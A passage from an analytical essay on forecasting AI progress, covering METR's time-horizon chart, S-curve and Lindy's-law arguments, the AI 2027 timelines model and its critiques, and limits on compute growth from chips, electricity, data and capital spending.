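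They could still argue that another breakthrough in 2026 started a third S-curve. That would fit their view that progress depends on new breakthroughs, but it can't be used to predict when progress will plateau unless someone can say in advance when the breakthroughs will stop. They leave that question to experts in the field.

The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted a later version of the paper under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past, and says the goal is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are rather than to establish a rigorous forecast. The researchers are right that the forecasts are fragile. METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no slowdown, but a slowdown is as hard to see in advance here as it was for solar power, so the chart cannot rule one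 out in the next year or two.

### Lindy's law

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the Wharton paper first in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of the solar projections. His main argument is that when nobody understands the process behind a trend, the default should be Lindy's law, the rule that something will typically last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the rapid growth of AI from 2019, so he expects it to continue for about seven more years, and he puts the chance of it ending within two years at 22 percent.

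The figure follows from a simple assumption. Suppose an observer comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend is t years old, its total life will exceed T years only if that fraction is less than t/T, so

probability of lasting more than T years = t/T

A seven-year-old trend has a 7/9, or 78 percent, chance of reaching nine years, and so a 22 percent chance of ending within two. Its chance of reaching fourteen years is one half. Alexander writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven is the median. The average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends would last extremely long.

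The answer depends on when the trend began. The table applies the formula in May 2026, when Alexander published his essay.

| Starting point | Age (years) | Chance of ending within two years | Even chance of ending by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom (2012) | 14 | 13% | 2040 |
| Start of the "scaling era" (2019) | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| First reasoning model (September 2024) | 1.7 | 54% | early 2028 |

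Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. He says the clock should start at the last change in the trend, and METR's figures show a change around 2024. Readers will choose the last row if they think reasoning models began a new wave, or an earlier row if they see one continuous process. Lindy's law can't settle the argument between Alexander and the Wharton researchers, because they would disagree about what value of t to use.

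It would not have helped past forecasters much either. In 1965 the airspeed record had been rising for 59 years, which implied a 16 percent chance that it would stop rising within the next eleven, and it did. In 1975 Moore's law was ten years old and had a 20 percent chance of lasting another forty years, which it roughly did. Neither outcome is surprising at those odds, but anyone who relied on the median would have been badly wrong both times.

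Alexander offers the law only as a default for people who treat AI as a black box. Even so, critics who claim to know nothing about the process but expect it to stop very soon have to justify that expectation.

### What one doubling means

Both sides have so far assumed that a doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They noted that in METR's formula, a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. They instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, using item-response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty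 together.

A more flexible curve always fits old data better, so they repeatedly fitted it to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Their estimates did better than METR's method on all twelve accuracy measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that within that range, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart. The leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2025.

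Even so, another of Nguyen and Fithian's results is evidence that the speed-up was real. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled estimates almost matched the points on METR's chart. METR's method seems to track ability well even where it gets the number of minutes wrong, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They do warn that longer tasks could contain another flat or unusually steep stretch. Nobody can yet say whether going from 27 hours to 100 would be a small or a very large improvement.

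Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the units. In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon h multiplies the odds of success on any given task by the same factor, about 1.8 if β is 0.6. The statisticians measure ability in log-odds, so a horizon that grows exponentially in human working time is a straight line on their scale.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" lack a proper basis. Chalmers raised the same problem for intelligence in general. This is a serious objection to treating the horizon as a measure of intelligence, but someone who only wants to know when AI could do a week's programming doesn't need a universal scale, because the chart already measures tasks in working hours.

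For that purpose the hours have to be roughly right, and they are less reliable than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the chart to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timed workers were systematically faster or slower than typical ones. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better workers, a possible bias that remains untested.

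### Benchmark tasks and real research

Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In a note on the chart's limitations, METR (2026) reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real office tasks from Epoch AI. The tasks suited language models, but even the best model fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

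AI research is the work that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and OpenAI has published figures on it. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks down the results by how long the tasks would take a person.

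| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the type of task. Agents completed 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used these figures and similar ones from Google to criticize the chart. He took each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number, and converted it into the 80 percent horizon that METR's trend would imply. The results were 33 times the 80 percent horizon measured inside OpenAI and 41 times the one measured inside Google. For the best models of September 2026, his conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes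 and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

Twelve minutes seems hard to reconcile with agents that complete nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours. METR's formula shows how both can be true. Fitting it to the two rows of the table, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints, gives these estimates:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
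| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This is a rough calculation from two data points per month, and the 80 percent figures lie well outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have given the agents different work in October than in March. But the result agrees fairly well with Naam's 12 minutes and with his finding that the 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly than in the extrapolations. It also shows that the 50 percent horizon on real research more than doubled in seven months, which Naam's choice of 80 percent hides. That implies a doubling time of about five months, longer than METR's latest 3.6 months but shorter than the seven months the chart began with.

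In an addendum, Naam addresses three criticisms of his article. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure, and METR's November results give this some support. METR found 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours, while Naam's conversion gives nearly the same length at 80 percent. If an 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of a 50 percent one, as in the earlier example, METR's result corresponds to an 80 percent horizon of only about five hours. Part of Naam's gap is therefore between the extrapolation and METR's tests, rather than between those tests and real work. The remaining gap is still large, since five hours is about 25 times 12 minutes.

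Another criticism is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't provide them either, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam calls this irresponsible. Until Anthropic publishes such data, outsiders can't tell whether its agents do better on everyday research.

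The remaining criticism is that METR removes tasks that turn out to be broken or unclear, while real assignments may depend on a missing password or file, or on a decision that only a manager can make. If 15 percent of assignments were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. A small share of impossible tasks can therefore make the 80 percent horizon very short, even for an agent that is good at everything else. It would also keep that horizon from growing much as models improve, which is roughly what the OpenAI figures show.

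This weakens Naam's case against the models more than his case against the forecasts. An AI company that wants to automate its research also has to deal with missing files and unclear instructions, either by reorganising the work or by keeping people available to help. In October OpenAI's agents still failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

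## The AI 2027 forecast and its faster-than-exponential curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, a few weeks after METR published its chart, describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI by March 2027 that can do all its coding, and superintelligence follows before the end of the year. Scott Alexander, who later argued against the S-curve objection, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he helped with the writing and can't take credit for the forecast itself.

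The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for all this, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. For the AI that automates coding, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2030. The medians were later because such an AI could not arrive much before 2027 but might take decades longer. Many readers nonetheless took the title to mean that the authors expected it all in 2027.

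### How the model extended METR's trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) contains the calculations behind the scenario's date. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, which it defines as an AI that completes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer.

Their simpler method extrapolated METR's 80 percent time horizon, which was 15 minutes for the best model of March 2025. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months. Lifland chose ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They put the current doubling time at 4.5 months, between METR's measurements of seven months for the period since 2019 and 3.5 months for the period since 2024.

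Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before, and a 10 percent chance that doublings would get longer. Jurkovic's figures were 50, 40 and 10 percent.

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take

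T + Td + Td² + … = T / (1 − d)

With a first doubling of 4 months and d = 0.9, all the doublings together take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. The starting horizon is not in the formula, so the total is the same whether that horizon is a second or a day. The forecasters' first doubling of 4.5 months gives a total of 45 months, which puts the infinite horizon in December 2028. The table compares this curve with one whose doubling time is constant, and neither curve accounts for AI speeding up research. A work-year is 2,000 hours.

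| Date | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Doublings shrinking by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| March 2026 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| November 2026 | 5.4 hours | 12 hours |
| March 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| March 2028 | 64 hours | 5 work-years |
| September 2028 | 161 hours | 7,000 work-years |
| December 2028 | 256 hours | infinite |

With t for the number of months since March 2025, the right-hand column follows

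horizon = 15 minutes × (45 / (45 − t))^6.6

This is von Foerster's population formula with a larger exponent, so the doubling time is a tenth of the time left before the curve becomes infinite, instead of half. The simulation never reaches that point because it stops at the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. The curve's shape still matters, because going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings, which would take 73 months at a constant rate but only 37 if each doubling is shorter than the last.

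Lifland put more weight on a second method. It started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, then added the time needed to close the gaps between such tests and real work. He allowed 18 months for longer tasks, for example, and six for working without ready-made feedback. This method gave him a median of December 2028, compared with August 2027 for the simpler one.

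### Why the doublings might get shorter

The forecasters mainly argued that doubling the length of a task requires fewer new skills when the task is already long. A person who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month project, whereas going from one day to two may require more that is new. They guessed that going from a week to a year might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week. Each step is between five and six doublings, and 0.9 multiplied by itself six times is 0.53, so a 10 percent reduction per doubling matches the guess. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* added that human ability hardly seems to depend on task length, since a good coder can write both short and long programs and a poor one can write neither.

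METR's researchers had made a more abstract argument. An AI that can complete every task human experts can, however long, has an infinite horizon by definition. If anyone builds one, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. The horizon could double at a steady rate for years and accelerate only at the end.

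The other reason was that AI would speed up AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic treated this as a separate effect and applied it to all three curves, so even the one they called exponential bent upwards. In Lifland's version, AI made software progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Software accounted for half of all progress. The other half came from computing power, which AI did not accelerate, so overall progress ended up a little under five times as fast.

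The trend objection applies to the first reason and the feedback objection to the second. In Lifland's preferred method, removing the feedback moved his median four years later, while changing the odds of shrinking doublings had little effect.

### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism came from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through the model's code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025.

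The physicist complained that the curve reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts. A Reddit user had reset the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds 36 doublings, and the model still gave a median arrival date of 2035 for a superhuman coder. The physicist also doubted the argument about skills, because language models learn from examples and there are many more tutorials for one-hour jobs than for one-year jobs.

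The model's equations for how AI speeds up research should also work for the recent past. But when run backwards, they implied that AI was slowing researchers down in 2022, with software progress at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI. With that effect included, the shrinking-doublings curve fitted METR's earlier data badly.

The physicist then fitted two accelerating curves to the data, each with three adjustable numbers. The curves were almost identical up to 2025, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. The physicist also listed six "stories", which showed how widely forecasts could differ while each had some claim to support from the same chart.

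| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings shrink by 20% | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Doublings shrink by 10% and AI speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster rate of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's seven-month doubling continues | 2031 | 2035 |
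| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | Never | Never |

The second method had the same problem with its ceiling as the solar and METR forecasts. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores, but they chose the ceiling themselves, setting it about a third above the best score they thought a human could get. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that AI had almost reached it. The simulation used dates that the forecasters had estimated by judgement instead of the S-curve.

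### The replies and the new model

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and published a full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December 2025. The group agreed that many curves fit the data and said the section on the six stories would have suited their own blog, but they defended modelling as better than intuition alone. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by a third party, supports the group on one point, arguing that titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places.

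They answered that nobody should lower the starting horizon and leave everything else the same, because they think how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. An AI with a horizon of a millisecond would be much further back on the curve, where doublings take longer, so the whole curve should shift to the right.

The date of the infinite horizon depends entirely on two uncertain numbers, the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which each later doubling is shorter than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic's range for the first doubling, 2.5 to 9 months, puts the date anywhere from April 2027 to September 2032. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, changing the reduction from 10 percent to 8 percent moves the date to November 2029, and changing it to 15 percent moves the date to September 2027.

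The poor match with earlier data came largely from a programming error. The intended setting was for AI to make software progress 1.87 times as fast halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code used 3.06. Correcting this moved the simpler method's median nine months later. It also made the shrinking-doublings curve fit the past much better, which the group put down partly to luck, since they had never tested it. After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median for the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30.

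They kept the curve and, on reflection, thought it had deserved more than 45 percent. To check its shape, Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave a d of 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. By his own estimates, the original curve accelerated too early and then too little. He found no better formula that was equally simple, so he kept the original one with a central d of 0.92.

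The replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), measures each doubling in effective compute instead of months. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of its software. Doublings now take longer if investment or chip supply slows, so the forecast curve can bend down as well as up. The intelligence explosion can also fizzle out or level off at a limit. The new model projected full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, mainly because it projected a smaller contribution from AI to research along the way.

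The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two main forecasters' median dates for artificial general intelligence, which they now define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
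| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved his forecast date 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, mostly before METR's chart existed. Both men already thought such an AI might come soon before they saw the chart, which gave their forecasts a more exact form.

### The scenario against events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February, compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. Measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to 75 percent in July as more data came in. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The quantitative measures varied widely. AI's boost to research was at only 17 percent of the predicted level, while AI companies' revenue was at 80 percent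 and later overtook the forecast.

The dates had already started moving closer again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon full automation required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate. They added two methods, one based on revenue and one, which they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

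Three months later they changed their minds much more sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

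The AI 2027 forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rather have alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

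| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the degree of automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | 2027 |
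| Keep only those runs of their own model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods start from the same METR estimate for one company. The last method also bases its forecast on the few runs that happened to match the new figure, even though such runs were very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

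Other people revised their forecasts too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions, many of them sceptical. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Whether the curve was right

Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, making the scenario close on the date that matters most, its curve could still be wrong. The curve can be compared directly with METR's time-horizon data, though only roughly, because METR has changed its tasks. METR's November 2026 figure of 27 hours corresponds to an 80 percent horizon of roughly five hours. The forecast for that date was 5.4 hours with a constant doubling time and 12 hours with a shrinking one, even before adding any speed-up from AI.

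The doubling time also fits the shrinking curve poorly. It should have fallen to 2.5 months by November, but METR measured 3.6, which the curve should have reached around the end of 2025. Growth was still faster than at the start of Lifland and Jurkovic's model, which assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months. Two of titotal's six stories have already failed, including the one with *AI 2027*'s own assumptions. But the programming error made that version too fast, so its failure is only weak evidence against the corrected model.

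The new forecasts therefore rest mainly on the feedback from AI to AI research, which the scenario also predicted, and only a little on the argument about month-long and year-long tasks. In the original model, the research speed-up grew as AI approached the level of the superhuman coder, so slower progress should have meant a later speed-up. Measured progress ran at about three quarters of the predicted pace, but the speed-up at Anthropic came early, if METR's estimate is right. The scenario was right about the feedback in outline but wrong about how it depends on the abilities that the benchmarks measure.

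Lifland's later view of the curve is harder to test. He expects the strong acceleration to begin when horizons reach weeks or months, and a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours is still less than one working week.

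## The growth of computing power for AI

In the model behind *AI 2027*, half of all AI progress came from computing power, or compute. The limits on compute are easier to measure than those on software, because chips, power stations and money all appear in accounts. If AI progress is on an S-curve, compute is therefore a good place to look for signs of a slowdown.

Researchers measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth for leading language models since 2020 at fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, whereas mobile phone use at its fastest doubled every year.

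### Training runs and chip supply

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown more slowly, by 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months.

A simple S-curve doesn't fit both that drop and the growth that followed, although the drop alone looks like the start of one. Measured as a continuous rate, 2.5-fold growth is about half as fast as sixfold growth. A logistic curve whose growth rate had halved since 2023 would have been about halfway to its ceiling in early 2024, so sales could have doubled only once more. They grew more than sixfold over the next two years. The surge of 2023 looks more like one of the sudden steps that Sood and Tellis found in other technologies.

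Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Google's chips show no such lull. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that their supplier, Broadcom, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The third-quarter total equalled the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used as the unit for AI computing power.

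Training runs can't keep outgrowing the supply of chips. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the chip supply 2.5-fold, that run's share of the world's AI compute doubles every year. A run that used 1 percent today would need 25 percent in less than five years, about the most Epoch AI thinks one company could devote to a single run. After that, training runs could grow only as fast as the chip supply, apart from small gains from running for longer. Leading companies are already taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled.

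Counting operations also understates the growth. Running a model as an agent depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips, which is where newer chips have improved most. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

Models have also become cheaper to run. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Its September 2026 estimate, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is about 13-fold a year. Falling costs matter for an intelligence explosion because they determine how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. But these estimates measure the price of abilities that models already have, so they don't show how fast the best model is improving.

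### The 2024 forecast

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, the rate Epoch had measured. The largest runs then took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so six more years of growth would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹. That would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page. The study estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow by 2030.

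| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within a training run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The study concluded that the trend could probably continue until 2030, with electricity the first limit to bind and chips the second.

The computing power used for training has so far exceeded the forecast. At fourfold annual growth, the largest run in July 2025 should have taken about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4, which xAI released that month, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Developers rarely disclose the size of their newer runs, but the hardware for larger ones exists. The forecast implies a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, could complete that run in under four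 weeks at 40 percent of its peak speed.

Epoch AI has since become more optimistic. Its *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time, or about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP if Grok 4 is the starting point. Epoch AI considers the growth of compute the main uncertainty after 2030, since a leading model would by then cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need more power than the largest power stations supply.

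### Electricity

Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the largest models of 2024, on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to reduce the power needed by a factor of four, simpler number formats by two and longer runs by three. Together, these would reduce it by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or a little under 6 gigawatts. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the figure for the end of the decade at 10 gigawatts, while the largest American power station can generate about 7. Companies can get round the limits of a single power station by linking several data centres with fibre-optic cable, because the sites only need to exchange results after each batch of training data.

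Estimates of the total have risen quickly. The 2024 study estimated that American AI data centres might have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. A later report by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI, covered in Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*, raised this to more than 50, and Ostrovsky gives 100 if current trends continue. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the first was based on utilities' planned supply and the last extends the growth in demand. Still, the upward revisions resemble those for solar power.

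Planning in advance has also mattered less than expected. Companies that could not get a grid connection installed gas turbines on site, and xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Power is cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI calculated that in 2030 the power supply for a training run would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips, even if developers had to pay for the power stations themselves.

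Electricity supply sets a limit further ahead, however. The power needs of AI data centres have been doubling every year. If they reach 100 gigawatts at the end of 2030 and keep doubling, by early 2033 they will exceed 477 gigawatts, the country's average electricity output in 2023.

Growth in the largest single sites may slow sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 and the record for computing capacity every seven. From 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, a seven-month doubling time would give about 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to be well ahead of today's record by then, but with only 3.7 million. Another company could build a bigger site, but one of that size takes about two years to build, so construction would have to be under way already.

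### Chip manufacturing

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory in a single package. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces how the shortage moved from packaging to memory. In late 2024 the scarce resource was packaging, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does for nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC expanded, and in 2025 memory became scarce instead. By the second half of that year, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. The shortage should last through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix. A Federal Reserve note (2026) also describes this memory as becoming a binding constraint.

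The processors themselves have been easier to get. In 2024 and 2025 the four companies used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. They could get more by outbidding makers of phones and laptops, but only until they use the whole supply. The 2024 study assumed that new chips become 44 percent faster each year, so the number of chips must rise about 1.7-fold a year for the computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold. It expected the supply of advanced wafers to grow by only 5 to 20 percent a year. On those figures, AI chips would need every advanced wafer in the world some time between 2029 and 2031. Growth in computing power would then fall to between 1.5- and 1.7-fold a year, unless manufacturers built factories much faster than they used to.

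The speed gains from using fewer bits in each calculation are also nearly exhausted. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), there is little or no room to go lower.

### Data and time

Developers get the best results from a given amount of compute by increasing model size and training data in equal proportion. Training a model thirty times as large on thirty times as much data takes 900 times the compute, so the need for data grows only as the square root of compute. In 2024 the largest known training sets contained about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held 500 trillion. If compute grew fourfold each year, developers would run out of text in about five years. Images and video might triple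 the supply.

Models can also generate their own training data, which is most useful where a program can check the results, as in mathematics and coding. The study estimated that generating this data would roughly double the cost of training, but left it out of its calculations because developers had not yet shown that it worked on a large scale. Since the arrival of reasoning models, practice on checkable problems has become a standard part of training, so data now looks like a less serious limit than the study assumed, at least for such problems.

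Training speed is limited because a model must finish one batch of data before starting the next, and each batch must pass through the model's layers in sequence, forwards and then backwards. Each layer performs four matrix multiplications in each direction, and each multiplication takes about 14 millionths of a second, so a layer takes at least 110 millionths of a second per batch, however many chips the developer has. This time adds up because large models have many layers and training takes many batches. The study calculated that these delays would still allow a nine-month run of at least 3 × 10³⁰ operations, 15 times the size needed in 2030.

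The other limit is how long developers are willing to let a training run last. Training runs have been getting about 20 percent longer each year, but Epoch AI doubts that any will exceed a year, because better methods would make the model outdated before it was finished. Extending runs from about 100 days to a year would give a one-time increase in training computation of a bit less than fourfold.

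### Money

Money is the nearest limit on this growth. Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70 percent a year, while the cash generated by their businesses was growing by 23 percent. At those rates, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. To keep increasing spending beyond the point where it exceeds cash, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

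Growth in spending explains much of the growth in compute. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the 1.70-fold growth in capital spending by 1.49 gives 2.53, close to the 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold. The match is partly luck, since capital spending also pays for buildings, but the same calculation can roughly estimate how much slower growth in spending would slow the growth in compute.

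| Growth in spending | Growth in computing power sold | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% a year | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| 23% a year, the same as cash | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| None | 1.5-fold | 21 months |

The table also shows how far spending could grow. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the largest technology companies' capital spending at $777 billion in 2026, up from $416 billion in 2025. Suppose spending keeps growing by 70 percent a year, while world output starts at about $120 trillion and grows by 5 percent a year, including inflation.

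| Year | Capital spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.8 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.2 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2030 | $6.5 trillion | 4.4% |
| 2031 | $11 trillion | 7.2% |
| 2034 | $54 trillion | 31% |
| 2037 | $266 trillion | 130% |

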